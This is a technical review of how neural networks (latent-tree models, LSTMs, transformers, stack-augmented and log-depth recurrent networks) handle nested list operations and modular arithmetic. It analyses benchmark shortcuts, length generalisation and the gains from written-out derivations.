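Some networks process a sentence by combining its parts in the order given by a tree. In the simplest version, experimenters supply the tree, while latent-tree models produce their own and are trained only on whether the final answer is right. Latent-tree models did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but Williams and others (2018) found that their trees did not match any recognised grammar and changed from run to run. Nangia and Bowman wanted to know whether the models did not need sensible trees for that task or could not learn them.

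Following the correct tree makes ListOps easy because the network only has to process one list at a time, whereas a network that reads from left to right has to keep every open list in memory.

Nangia and Bowman trained on 90,000 examples and tested on 10,000. A tree network that received the correct trees scored 98.7%. An LSTM, which uses no trees, averaged 71.5% over four runs. The two latent-tree models did worse than the LSTM, averaging 60.7% (RL-SPINN) and 57.6% (ST-Gumbel). Trees from different runs of the same latent-tree model agreed barely more than random trees do. Nangia and Bowman suspect that these models kept changing how they parsed and so never learned to use any one parsing strategy well. Training on up to 990,000 examples didn't close the gap, and the LSTM gained more from the extra data than the latent-tree models did.

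### How much of a nested list a network can ignore

An LSTM that scores 71.5% could get many answers right without evaluating the nested lists correctly. The maximum of five random digits is 9 with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and it is 8 or 9 with probability 67%. Once a 9 has appeared in a MAX list, the rest of the list, including any lists nested inside it, cannot change the result.

Nesting can make the shortcut even more accurate. If a MAX list contains three random digits and an inner MIN list of four random digits, a network that skips the inner list goes wrong only when the inner minimum is larger than all three outer digits. The largest outer digit equals m with probability ((m+1)³ − m³)/1000, and the inner minimum exceeds m with probability ((9−m)/10)⁴. Summing the product over all m gives 0.020, so the network is right 98% of the time. If the outer operator were SM, skipping the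 inner list would work only when its minimum is 0, which happens 34% of the time, still far better than guessing because minima tend to be small.

The number of nested brackets is therefore a poor measure of how much computation an answer requires. Depth also varies randomly in the original data, because each argument has some probability of becoming another list. Nangia and Bowman wrote that they knew of no reasonably effective strategy that differed much from the correct parse. Their comparison partly accounts for shortcuts, because the LSTM could use them too and still scored 27 points lower than the network with the correct trees. But the scores do not show how deep a list the LSTM could evaluate without shortcuts.

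### Training to depth 5, testing at 7 and 8

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) rebuilt the dataset in *The Neural Data Router* to test depth generalisation. They measured what they call dependency depth, the depth of nesting left after removing the arguments that don't determine the answer. MIN and MAX keep only the argument they select, MED keeps one or two, and SM keeps all of them. If the 2 in the example above were a 9, MAX would return 9 whatever the MIN list contained, and the dependency depth would fall from 3 to 2.

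Csordás and colleagues trained their networks on a million expressions with depths up to 5. They used expressions of depth 6 to choose settings and tested on depths 7 and 8 (an appendix mentions only 7). No expression in any set was longer than 50 tokens. They also built a second task from nested additions and multiplications modulo 10, with the same split by depth. All the scores below are averages over five seeds.

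| Network | ListOps, trained depths | ListOps, deeper | Arithmetic, trained depths | Arithmetic, deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Transformer | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Transformer with relative positions | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| The same with a copy gate and a choice of position types | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
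| Neural Data Router | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Every network was nearly perfect at the trained depths, so a test set limited to those depths would not have distinguished them. The weaker scores on deeper expressions are hard to interpret. An inner list that determines the answer may still have a value that is easy to guess, so a score of 0.74 does not mean that the transformer evaluated 74% of the expressions properly. Products also make values easier to guess in the arithmetic task, since the product of two random digits is 0 modulo 10 in 27% of cases, and Csordás and colleagues don't describe any pruning for that task.

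The plain transformers also had fewer layers on ListOps, with 6 compared to the Neural Data Router's 20 in training and 24 in testing. Csordás and colleagues say that they could not get plain transformers of comparable size to perform well, even at the nesting depths used in training. They therefore compared the best networks they could train, which does not isolate the effect of the new components.

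### Waiting for the inner brackets

The Neural Data Router is a looped transformer, meaning that it applies the same layer repeatedly. An operation it has learned is therefore available at every step, which is why sharing weights also helped with the two-step questions. But repeating a layer is not enough. In the example above, the model must compute MIN before MAX and MAX before the outer sum, while keeping the 6 and the 9 unchanged for several steps.

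The copy gate lets them wait. At each step, a position computes a candidate vector u and a gate g between 0 and 1, and its new vector is

g × u + (1 − g) × old vector.

Each component of the vector has its own gate value. With g near 0, the position copies its vector to the next step. Training starts with g at about 0.05, so copying is the default. The gate depends on what the position has just read from other positions, so it can open once the position has the inputs it needs.

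The second component, geometric attention, favours the nearest match. Each position checks the others from the closest outwards and gives each one a probability of being a match. A token's attention weight is its own probability times the probability that no closer token matched. If the three nearest tokens match with probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, their weights are 0.1, 0.81 and 0.081. Ordinary attention would give the second and third equal weight if they matched equally well. A directional term adds separate learned scores for tokens on the left and right, so a position can restrict its search to one side. The network never uses a position number or a distance that it might not have seen in training.

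Csordás and colleagues traced the attention patterns on an expression with a depth of 4. It contains these lists:

- MAX of 2, 4, 0, 8 and 9
- MIN of 1, 7, 4 and the result of MAX
- the first MED, of the result of MIN and 7
- the second MED, of 8, 5 and 8
- the outer sum, of the first MED's result, 5, the second MED's result, 0 and 7

| Step | What the attention patterns suggest |
|---|---|
| 0 | The digits in the MAX list and in the second MED list attend to their operators. MIN has three of its four arguments. |
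| 1 | The result of MAX, 9, reaches the position of its operator. |
| 2 | The result of the second MED, 8, reaches its operator. |
| 3 | The position of MAX begins to act as an argument of MIN. |
| 6 | The result of MIN, 1, reaches its operator, and the first MED now has both arguments. |
| 7 | The first MED collects 1 and 7, whose median is 4. |

The outer sum is then 4 + 5 + 8 + 0 + 7 = 24, which is 4 modulo 10. Lists that don't depend on each other are evaluated in parallel, so the number of steps grows with the depth of the expression instead of its length. The network also takes a legitimate shortcut at step 1, where it can copy the 9 at once because no digit is larger.

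The trace is suggestive, but it comes from attention patterns in inspected examples, and Csordás and colleagues found some of the same patterns in a plain transformer with relative positions. Better evidence comes from a simpler task, where the network applies a series of functions to one of eight symbols. Each function rearranges the symbols, so the network cannot ignore the input symbol. The networks were trained on up to five functions and tested on nine or ten. The plain transformer scored 0.13, no better than guessing. With the functions listed in reverse order, geometric attention without the gate scored 0.15, the gate with relative positions scored 0.19, and the full Neural Data Router scored 1.00.

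It also needed enough layers. On the same reversed task, accuracy was 0.99 with 12 layers, 0.62 with 10 and 0.24 with 8, although all three versions were perfect on the lengths used in training. Csordás and colleagues estimate that ListOps takes two layers per level of nesting plus a few extra. By that rule, 24 layers can handle roughly ten levels, and a deeper expression would need more repetitions of the layer.

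### Stacks, trees and longer lists

*Ordered Memory* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) built the nesting into a recurrent network more directly, by giving it a row of memory slots that works like a stack. For each new symbol, attention selects the slot where the symbol belongs, and a learned function merges the partial results that are no longer needed separately. The network scored 99.97% on the original ListOps, and the trees recovered from its attention matched the correct ones completely. Havrylov and others (2019) had already reached 99.2% with another latent-tree model, so the failure Nangia and Bowman saw was due to the two models they tested, not to latent-tree models in general.

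A stack alone did not solve the task. When Shen and colleagues replaced the merging function with a simpler one, accuracy fell to 63.1%. Their ListOps test used the original data, so it shows that the network learned to parse but not that it could handle deeper nesting than in its training data. A logic task gives some evidence that it could. After training on expressions with up to six operators, the network scored 92% on those with twelve, compared with 69% for an LSTM.

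Choosing which neighbouring parts to combine is normally an all-or-nothing decision, which is hard to train. *Modeling Hierarchical Structures with Continuous Recursive Neural Networks* (2021) makes the choice gradual, so training can adjust it in small steps. *On the Design Space Between Transformers and Recursive Neural Nets* (2024) reports that these networks generalise exceptionally well to longer ListOps inputs without receiving the trees. Because they and the Neural Data Router can both delay an update until the parts below are ready, the 2024 paper treats them as intermediate forms between tree networks and transformers.

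The Neural Data Router does less well outside the conditions of its original test. *Beam Tree Recursive Cells* (2023) reports that the router performed poorly on the original ListOps data. Even with a million training examples, it generalised worse than Ordered Memory, continuous recursive networks and the paper's own new tree network.

Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2025), in *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems*, trained it on only one to three levels of nesting, and its accuracy dropped sharply on deeper lists. Their own system stayed much more accurate. It repeatedly selects a list that contains only digits, solves it and puts the result back in its place. The system learns to select and solve, but the designers supplied the loop, and the selector's training set included partly simplified expressions. Its success is therefore better evidence that a network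 can apply a given procedure reliably than that it can discover one.

Long Range Arena, a benchmark for networks that process long inputs, made ListOps widely known but is a weak test of composition. Its version allows up to ten arguments per list and uses inputs of around 2,000 tokens, but it does not control depth. The maximum of ten random digits is 9 in 65% of cases, and the minimum is 0 equally often. A network that read only the operator could average about 38% on such lists by answering 9 for MAX and 0 for MIN and guessing for the other two operators.

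In *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2024) used the benchmark's test set more informatively by training models on original ListOps inputs of up to 100 tokens and testing them on longer ones, including those from Long Range Arena.

| Network | Original test set | 200–300 tokens | 900–1,000 tokens | Long Range Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.0% | 15.6% | 9.6% | 8.1% |
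| Looped transformer with a gate | 83.2% | 17.6% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Transformer reading in chunks, with a memory | 58.3% | 37.7% | 25.0% | 31.1% |

Without its gate, the looped transformer scored only 59.1% on the original test set, which supports the idea that positions need a way to wait. But the gate did not help much with longer inputs. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea suggest that ordinary attention over all tokens, which this network used, becomes noisier as inputs get longer. The chunked network limits how many tokens it attends to at once, which may be why it did better on longer inputs. However, it cuts the input at fixed intervals regardless of the brackets, and its 31.1% is below what the operator-only rule would score on random digits, so the score is little evidence that it evaluates nested lists.

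### Filling in the inner values first

A network can also write out the value of every inner list, which splits the computation into single operations. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) tested this with masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens from the visible ones and so can produce an answer in any order. The usual method first fills in the token the model is most confident about, which may depend on others that are still hidden.

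In this version of ListOps, the model outputs one digit per operation. For SM(MAX(MIN(2, 5), 7), MIN(3, 8)), the correct output is 2730. The 2 is the result of the left MIN, the 7 of MAX, and the 3 of the right MIN. The 0 is the sum, 7 + 3 = 10, modulo 10. If the model fills in the last digit first, it has to evaluate the whole expression in one pass. Layered decoding avoids this by filling in both MIN results first, then MAX and then the sum. Each digit then takes only one operation on digits that are already visible, provided the earlier results are right.

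Kim and No trained an eight-layer transformer on 200,000 expressions with depths from 1 to 5. Under layered decoding, it got the complete output right for 99.6% of expressions at depth 5, but only 33.0% at depth 6 and 1.7% at depth 7. The order of decoding cannot explain this drop, because first filling in the digit the model was most confident about gave the same scores at depths 5 and 6, and 1.3% at depth 7.

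Order did matter in their other experiments. On 32-digit additions with carries passing through at least 28 columns, a model trained on partial answers chosen by its own confidence got 90.8% right when it first filled in the digit it was most confident about, and 100% when it worked from right to left. On ListOps, the same training method lowered accuracy at depth 5 to 78.2%, and a method that gives extra weight to easy tokens lowered it to 47.8%, even though both models used layered decoding, which works from the inside out.

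Kim and No do not identify what fails at depth 6. The positional encoding is one candidate. It has a separately learned vector for each position, and deeper expressions tend to be longer, so they reach positions that were rare in training. The model also has to work out which operation each blank belongs to, because the output contains only digits. It could get this wrong even if it had learned all four operations perfectly.

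The scoring somewhat exaggerates the drop, since one wrong digit makes the whole output wrong. In an expression with 15 operations, an independent error rate of 7% per operation would reduce accuracy to about 33%. The Neural Data Router only had to get the final digit right, and a later MIN or MAX can hide an earlier mistake. Its accuracy of 0.99 at depths 7 and 8 is therefore not directly comparable to the diffusion model's 0.33 at depth 6, although both networks had trained on expressions up to depth 5.

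## Modular arithmetic with and without brackets on longer expressions

ListOps includes minimum and maximum operations, so a network can often get the answer right without evaluating every list. This is harder in arithmetic modulo 5. Delétang and colleagues included two versions of this arithmetic in their benchmark of 15 tasks, on which they trained 20,910 networks. One version uses flat expressions without brackets, such as 1+2−4, and the other uses expressions with brackets that can nest to any depth.

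### Scores on the two tasks

The benchmark is built on the Chomsky hierarchy, Noam Chomsky's 1956 classification of formal languages, which also sorts tasks by the kind of memory they require. Arithmetic without brackets is on the lowest level, where a finite-state machine is enough. Arithmetic with brackets is one level up and needs a stack, because brackets can be nested to any depth. Harder tasks, such as writing a string twice, need a tape, a memory whose cells the machine can reach in any order.

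Delétang and colleagues tested whether the abilities of trained networks match these levels. They gave a simple recurrent network with 256 units a stack, a tape or no extra memory, and compared each version with an LSTM and a five-layer transformer. The scores below are for lengths 41 to 500, after training on lengths up to 40. For the transformer, the best run is also the best of five positional encodings.

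| Network | Flat, best | Flat, average over seeds | Bracketed, best | Bracketed, average over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 100% | 100% | 41.3% | 34.6% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 59.2% | 53.1% |
| Recurrent with a stack | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 75.8% |
| Recurrent with a tape | 100% | 100% | 95.4% | 60.9% |
| Transformer | 24.2% | 23.1% | 32.5% | 28.2% |

The recurrent networks behave as the hierarchy predicts. All of them solve modular arithmetic without brackets from every random seed, and only those with a stack or a tape come close to solving the version with brackets. The transformer fails even on the version without brackets, which is at the lowest level of the hierarchy.

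The transformer's score on expressions with brackets is worse than it looks. Random guessing gives 20%, but always giving the most common answer, presumably 0 because products are so often 0, probably gives about 31%. A convolutional network, which processes its input through small sliding windows, scored 31.2%, and transformers with 15, 20 or 25 layers scored exactly 31.0% whenever they trained for at least a million steps. Such different networks are unlikely to agree so closely unless they all give the most common answer. Compared with a 31% baseline, the transformer did almost no better and the plain recurrent network did about ten points better.

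A network with a stack may also fail to use it well. An LSTM with a stack reached only 61.0% on the bracketed task, barely more than without one. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the LSTM's ability to count interferes with its use of the stack, because its internal state then need not settle into a small set of values that work together with the stack.

### Five states or twenty-five

Delétang and colleagues write that a machine with five states, one for each possible running result, can solve the flat task. This is true if the machine works strictly from left to right and reads each operator together with the digit after it. If multiplication comes before addition, five states are too few. For example, 1+3 and 3+1 both give 4, but appending ×2 gives 1+3×2, which is 2 modulo 5, and 3+1×2, which is 0. The machine must store the sum of the finished terms and the value of the current term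 separately, which takes 5 × 5 = 25 states. If it reads one symbol at a time, it must also store the last operator, which raises the totals to at most 20 states for left-to-right evaluation and 60 when multiplication comes first.

The benchmark's own example shows that its bracketed expressions follow the school rule of multiplying before subtracting. The example is −(1−2)×(4−3×(−2)), with the answer 0 modulo 5. Under the school rule, the last bracket is 4+6 = 10, which is 0 modulo 5, so the product is 0. Working from left to right, that bracket would be 1×(−2) = −2, which is 3 modulo 5, and the answer would be 3.

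The flat example, 1+2−4, contains no multiplication and settles nothing, but the scores do. Suppose that all digits and operators are equally likely and that evaluation runs from left to right. Let p be the probability that the running result is 0 in a long expression. After an addition or subtraction, which happens two times in three, the result is 0 with probability 1/5. After a multiplication, it is 0 if the new digit is 0 or the old result was. This gives

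p = (2/3)(1/5) + (1/3)(1/5 + 4p/5),

and so p = 3/11, or about 27%. A network that always answered 0 would score 27%. Under the school rule, it would score only about 20%, because a single digit that stands alone as a term is enough to make the whole sum uniform. The convolutional network scored 20.1% on the flat task and the 25-layer transformers 19.9 to 20.0%. Networks that learn nothing else usually learn the commonest answer, so the flat task almost certainly uses the school rule too. The recurrent networks' perfect scores are then more impressive than the five-state description suggests.

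### What the stack network learned

The network's stack is a column of cells, each holding eight numbers. After each symbol, the network computes weights for three actions: putting a new item on top, removing the top item, and leaving the stack alone. The weights add up to 1, and the new stack is the weighted average of the three outcomes. These weights are easier to train than all-or-nothing choices, but a weight of 0.98 instead of 1 slightly blurs the contents, and over hundreds of symbols this blurring may account for some of the errors.

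Delétang and colleagues plotted these weights as the trained network read a bracketed expression. The network stored an item on the stack when a bracket opened, left the stack unchanged at digits and operators, and removed an item when a bracket closed, as a textbook stack machine would. The procedure runs as follows on −(1−2)×(4−3×(−2)).

| Symbols read | Value in hand | Stack afterwards (top item last) |
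|---|---|---|
| − ( | none | "0 −" |
| 1 − 2 | 4 | "0 −" |
| ) | 0 − 4, which leaves 1 | empty |
| × ( | none | "1 ×" |
| 4 − 3 × ( | none | "1 ×", "4 − 3 ×" |
| − 2 | 3 | "1 ×", "4 − 3 ×" |
| ) | 4 − 3×3, which leaves 0 | "1 ×" |
| ) | 1 × 0 = 0 | empty |

The item "4 − 3 ×" shows why the order of operations matters. A machine that computed 4 − 3 first would store "1 ×" instead and get the wrong answer.

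The plot is good evidence for when the network stores and retrieves, but weaker evidence for what it stores, because the plot reduces each cell's eight numbers to one colour. Delétang and colleagues describe the stored item as the last result. Under the school rule, the item has to contain more than that, and the network's high score on long expressions suggests that it does.

The same kind of network never put anything on its stack when the task was parity, which doesn't require one. Its internal states formed four groups, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last symbol, although two would have been enough.

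### New positions are only part of the transformer's problem

Delétang and colleagues suspected that the cause was the unfamiliar values that positional encodings take on long inputs. Their evidence comes from a different task, reversing a string. They plotted the first layer's output vectors in two dimensions. The vectors for inputs of length 50 looked much like those for length 40, the longest in training, but those for length 150 were in an entirely different part of the plot.

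Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, tested the explanation by removing the unfamiliar position values. At each training step, they drew random positions between 1 and 2,048, sorted them and assigned them to the symbols in order. Four symbols might get the positions 17, 310, 922 and 1,650 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4. These positions still show the order of the symbols, and large position numbers appear many times during training even though no input is longer than 40 symbols. For a test input of 500 symbols, they drew 500 positions from the same range.

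This fixed only some of the benchmark's tasks, though it should have fixed most of them if unfamiliar positions were the main obstacle. With an encoding based on the distance between symbols, the best score rose from 58.3 to 95.1% on string reversal and from 54.0 to 100% on finding a missing symbol in a repeated string. Scores on the two arithmetic tasks hardly changed.

| Encoding | Flat, ordinary | Flat, randomised | Bracketed, ordinary | Bracketed, randomised |
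|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | – | 31.0% | – |
| Sines and cosines | 20.5% | 25.7% | 28.3% | 33.8% |
| Relative distance | 21.8% | 28.1% | 30.3% | 34.9% |
| Penalty for distance (ALiBi) | 24.2% | 21.2% | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Rotation (RoPE) | 21.6% | 25.5% | 25.1% | 32.7% |
| Learned vectors | 20.2% | 21.1% | 25.1% | 31.9% |

These figures come from the best runs. Averaged over seeds, the randomised distance encoding reached 24.9% on the flat task and 28.8% on the bracketed one, both below the 31% that a constant answer scores. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) draws positions from a continuous range instead of a fixed set of whole numbers, and also reports better results on longer inputs.

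In one task where order is irrelevant, the network receives a list of steps around a circle of five places, each +1, −1 or 0, and must give the final place. This is a sum modulo 5 without brackets or products. The best transformer scored only 61.9%, even though it used no positional encoding and so unfamiliar positions could not arise.

Delétang and colleagues found that this network's first layer computes each kind of step's share of the input, so one extra step changes those shares less in a longer list. At length 20, the network's final vectors form five clear groups, one per answer. On longer lists, the groups move closer together until the network can no longer separate them. The same dilution of each step's effect makes parity hard for transformers. Ruoss and colleagues name less sharply focused attention as a further cause of failure.

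More training and larger networks didn't help either. Delétang and colleagues varied the number of layers from 5 to 25 and training steps from 100,000 to 10 million, but the flat score stayed between 19.9% and 24.8%. They do not rule out very late grokking.

Changing the attention mechanism improved flat arithmetic more than any of this. Ruoss and colleagues also tried the nearest-match attention from the Neural Data Router, without the copy gate or repeated layer. The best run reached 43.6% on the flat task and 36.5% on the bracketed one, but the flat average was only 27.2%, so most seeds gained little.

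### Merging neighbours in a tree

A five-layer transformer takes the same few steps whether the input has 5 symbols or 500. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) built a network whose number of steps grows slowly with the length of the input. It turns each symbol into a vector, then uses one learned function to merge neighbouring vectors in pairs. It repeats this with the same function until one vector is left, and computes the answer from that vector. Each round halves the number of vectors, so 500 symbols take nine rounds, compared with 500 steps for an ordinary recurrent network.

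One can start evaluating an expression in the middle because any stretch of it can be summarised by what it does to the result before it. Pert and colleagues evaluate from left to right, so +3 turns a running result x into x+3, ×2 turns it into 2x, and −4 turns it into x+1 (modulo 5). In 1+3×2−4, merging the first two of these operations gives 2(x+3), which is 2x+1 modulo 5. Merging the third gives 2x+2, and x = 1 gives the answer, 4. Merging ×2 and −4 first gives 2x+1, and putting +3 in front gives 2x+2 again. Any such stretch, however long, reduces to one of 25 functions ax+b, with a and b between 0 and 4.

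An operation is associative if the result doesn't depend on which neighbours are merged first. Pert and colleagues start their merging function close to an associative one, but do not force it to be associative. A small network computes a gate for each of the two vectors, and the function adds the gated vectors. Early in training, this is little more than addition, which is associative.

The network averaged 100.0% on flat arithmetic at lengths 41 to 500, after training on lengths up to 40. Changing the merging function in the same tree lowered the score to 32.6% with plain addition of the vectors, 60.8% with a linear function and 82.3% with the gated cell from Ordered Memory. All of them scored 100% on parity and on the walk around the circle, where order makes no difference. Training details also mattered. With the standard Adam optimiser and no dropout (randomly switching off parts of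 a network during training), nine of ten seeds scored above 95%, but the tenth ended at 40.2%.

An ordinary recurrent network and an LSTM also scored 100% on arithmetic without brackets, so the tree's advantage there is that it needs fewer consecutive steps. The tree was more accurate than the recurrent network on tasks that depend on remembering the first few symbols. In a tree, the first symbol passes through as many steps as the last, whereas a recurrent network has to retain it through every later update.

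The tree network solved 18 of 21 finite-state tasks perfectly. The exceptions were single-bracket matching with depth limits of 6, 8 and 12, where it scored 98.5%, 98.1% and 96.0%. Pert and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in the training data. For the depth limit of 6, they counted how often different combinations of partial results occur in strings of different lengths. Many combinations were rare in strings of up to 40 symbols but common in long ones. Training on strings of up to 100 symbols raised all three scores to at least 99.9%.

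Nested lists are harder for this design because the tree cuts the input at fixed places, regardless of the brackets. A stretch may therefore contain several brackets whose partners lie outside it. If depth is unlimited, no fixed number of functions can summarise every such stretch, and even a modest depth requires many. Pert and colleagues trained networks on a million ListOps inputs with 5 to 40 tokens, up to three levels of nesting and at most nine arguments per list. Their tests with up to 14 arguments cover the same range of lengths at both depth limits, so they isolate the effect of depth.

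| Network | Depth up to 3 | Depth up to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered Memory's cell in a nested tree | 79.1% | 51.6% |
| Ordered Memory's cell in a balanced tree | 79.1% | 53.1% |
| Log-depth recurrent unit | 69.7% | 49.0% |
| Transformer with a distance penalty | 63.3% | 41.7% |
| LSTM | 62.7% | 48.1% |

The log-depth unit lost about 21 points when depth increased, leaving it less than a point ahead of the LSTM. Its perfect composition of flat expressions evidently did not carry over to nested ones, although penalizing non-associative merges improved its ListOps results somewhat.

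### Why one transformer scored 20% and another 76%

Pert and colleagues also trained transformers on flat arithmetic. Those without positional encoding averaged 76.0% on lengths 41 to 500 with each of the three seeds. In the original benchmark, the best transformer scored 24.2%, and those without positional encoding scored 20.1%. Both studies used arithmetic modulo 5, the same operators and the same training and test lengths.

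Scoring can't explain the difference, because the original benchmark reported the best of many runs, which should favour the older figure, while Pert and colleagues reported averages. The amount of training probably doesn't explain it either, since Ruoss and colleagues and Pert and colleagues both trained on 256 million examples. Pert and colleagues also used a different optimiser (AMSGrad), increased the learning rate gradually and penalised large weights. If those changes had made transformers better at modular arithmetic, they should have improved results on other tasks too, but the averages for transformers without positional encoding show no sign of this.

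| Task | Ruoss and colleagues, longer inputs | Pert and colleagues, trained lengths | Pert and colleagues, longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat arithmetic modulo 5 | 20.0% | 94.9% | 76.0% |
| Walk around a circle of five | 33.9% | 84.8% | 20.0% |
| Parity | 50.4% | 90.1% | 50.1% |

On the walk, which is also a sum modulo 5, the newer transformer did worse and scored no better than guessing.

One difference is that the newer network could detect the order of its symbols. Without positional encoding, the older network could not, because it attended to the whole input at once. The newer one scored 90.1% at the trained lengths on a task that compares the first symbol with the last, a score that a network could not reach if it had only the count of each symbol. The most likely source of the order information is a restriction that lets each position attend only to earlier ones.

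A second difference is the rule for the correct answer. Pert and colleagues ignore the school rule that multiplication comes before addition and subtraction, saying that a finite-state machine cannot follow it. The machine with 25 states does follow it. Working from left to right instead makes the task much easier, because ×0 erases everything before it. In 4+3−2×0+1, the answer is then 1 whatever the first three digits are. Under the school rule, ×0 cancels only the 2, so the answer is 4+3+1 = 8, which is 3 modulo 5.

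This allows a network to do well by reading only the end of a long expression. Each pair of an operator and a digit is ×0 with probability 1/15, if all digits and operators are equally likely. Suppose a network reads the last k pairs correctly and assumes that the result before them was 0, which is true with probability 3/11. It goes wrong only if none of the k pairs is ×0 and the assumption is false, so its expected accuracy is

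1 − (8/11) × (14/15)^k.

This comes to 32% for one pair, 55% for seven, 75.9% for 16 and 97.7% for 50. The 76.0% is almost exactly what a network would get from the last 16 pairs, or 32 symbols.

The other scores also fit a limit of 32 symbols. A network that is always right on parity up to length 32 and guesses from 33 to 40 would average 90% over the trained lengths, and the transformer scored 90.1%. The same calculation gives 84% for the walk and 95.2% for flat arithmetic, close to the reported 84.8% and 94.9%. The limit is inferred from these scores, and its origin is unclear because Pert and colleagues don't list it among the transformer's settings. But it would explain why three seeds agreed so exactly and why the network fell to chance on every longer input where early symbols matter. With the school rule, such a network would also score about 20% on flat arithmetic, because the unread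 terms would make the sum nearly uniform.

The 76.0% is thus no evidence that transformers have become better at flat arithmetic since 2022. The same caution applies to other scores from that comparison, such as the linear recurrent network's 76.5% and the 54.4% of the transformer with a distance penalty. The log-depth unit's 100% is more trustworthy because the unit also scored 100% on parity and on the walk, where missing a single symbol would usually reduce a network to guessing. However, it has not been shown to learn flat arithmetic under the school rule, which the recurrent networks of 2022 apparently did.

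Two benchmarks can therefore share a task name, a modulus and a range of lengths yet differ greatly in difficulty. Here the order of operations alone raises the score for always answering 0 from 20% to 27%, and the score for reading only the last 32 symbols from about 20% to 76%. A table of results shows neither change unless it also includes a task such as parity, on which reading only the end does no better than guessing.

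## Evaluating expressions with and without written steps

The transformers that failed on bracketed arithmetic modulo 5 had to give the answer in a single pass. People usually simplify one part of a long expression, copy out the rest, and repeat. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared these two methods in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, first with proofs and then with trained networks. Their expressions use brackets and all four arithmetic operations on numbers modulo a prime.

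### A limit on answering directly

The negative result assumes that the circuit classes TC0 and NC1 differ. If they do, then for any prime modulus, number of layers and polynomial limit on the network's width, there is some length n for which no transformer within those limits can evaluate every expression of up to n symbols in one pass. The theorem covers transformers whose internal numbers have on the order of log n bits.

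The proof turns Boolean formulas into arithmetic expressions. A Boolean formula combines the values true and false with NOT, AND and OR. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, each operation has an arithmetic counterpart.

| Boolean formula | Arithmetic expression |
|---|---|
| NOT x | 1 − x |
| x AND y | x × y |
| x OR y | 1 − (1 − x) × (1 − y) |

For example, (NOT a) OR (b AND c) becomes 1 − (1 − (1 − a)) × (1 − b × c). With a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the expression equals 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, and the formula is false. Each part of the formula translates into an expression whose value is 0 or 1, so the translation works for every prime modulus.

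Suppose a transformer with a fixed number of layers could evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. It could then evaluate any Boolean formula translated into an arithmetic expression. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating Boolean formulas is as hard as any problem in NC1. The translation and one pass through the transformer both stay within TC0, so TC0 would contain all of NC1, contrary to the assumption.

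The translation has to find each bracket's partner, which TC0 circuits can do by computing the nesting depth at every position at once. Bracketed arithmetic is therefore hard in this sense because of the need to evaluate what is inside the brackets, level after level, rather than the need to match them.

### One reduction per line

Feng and colleagues also prove that this limit disappears if the network writes out its work. For any maximum length n, there is a transformer with five layers and five attention heads per layer that evaluates every expression up to that length. The width of its vectors depends on the modulus but not on n. In each line, the network carries out the leftmost operation that has plain numbers for both inputs and doesn't have to wait for a neighbouring operation, and it copies everything else. For example, evaluating 7×(6+5+4×5) modulo 11 takes four steps.

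| Line | Next operation |
|---|---|
| 7×(6+5+4×5) | 6+5 = 11, which leaves 0 |
| 7×(0+4×5) | 4×5 = 20, which leaves 9 |
| 7×(0+9) | 0+9 = 9, and the brackets disappear |
| 7×9 | 63, which leaves 8 |
| 8 | none |

In the second line, 0+4 is not ready because the 4 belongs to a product.

The network can generate each symbol from only a few symbols in the previous line. The first two layers compute the current position's distance from the last equals sign. The third layer uses this distance to fetch five symbols from the corresponding place in the previous line, then uses a stored table to check whether they contain an operation that is ready to evaluate and, if so, to find its result. The fourth layer keeps only the leftmost such operation. Replacing its three symbols with the result shifts everything after it two places to the left, or four if a pair of brackets is also removed. The fifth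 layer accounts for this shift by copying each remaining symbol from further along in the previous line.

Writing out the steps adds depth because each new symbol passes through all five layers and then becomes part of the input for the next one. The derivation above has 23 symbols after the first equals sign, so a result can pass through up to 115 layers in sequence instead of five. Longer expressions have longer derivations, so the available depth grows with the problem. (Looping adds depth without any writing. The looped transformer in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained on Boolean formulas nested up to 8 levels deep and was still over 90% accurate at depth 14.)

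The format suits transformers because attention can reach back to any symbol in the previous line. Feng and colleagues prove that a recurrent network of constant size cannot solve the task in this format, because its fixed-size state cannot hold a long line that it must copy.

### Up to six operators, then up to eighteen

In their experiments, Feng and colleagues used expressions modulo 11 with four, five or six operators, training on a million examples of each size and testing on 100,000 others. They built each expression backwards from an answer that was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, so always giving the same answer is right only 9% of the time, much less often than on the bracketed modulo-5 benchmark. Memorising would not help much either, since there are about 38 million expressions with four operators even without brackets.

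Three-layer transformers trained on full derivations were almost perfect at all three expression sizes. Networks trained only on final answers did much worse, even with four or five layers. Extra layers usually helped them, but their accuracy fell as the expressions grew.

The two groups differ in how much detail they were taught as well as in depth. A derivation for six operators can have about 60 symbols, and the training loss counted each one, whereas the other networks learned from the answer alone. More detailed teaching can make a large difference by itself, as it did when the networks of Altabaa and colleagues had to find an edge in a list. The arithmetic experiment therefore shows that training on derivations works, but not how much of the benefit comes from the added depth.

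A network can learn from imperfect derivations. In a test with ten operators, Feng and colleagues deleted 30% of the intermediate steps in the training derivations and put a random wrong symbol into 30% of those that remained. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 95.8%. Because the errors are random, the correct symbol is still the most common one in any given situation, and the network always writes the symbol to which it assigns the highest probability.

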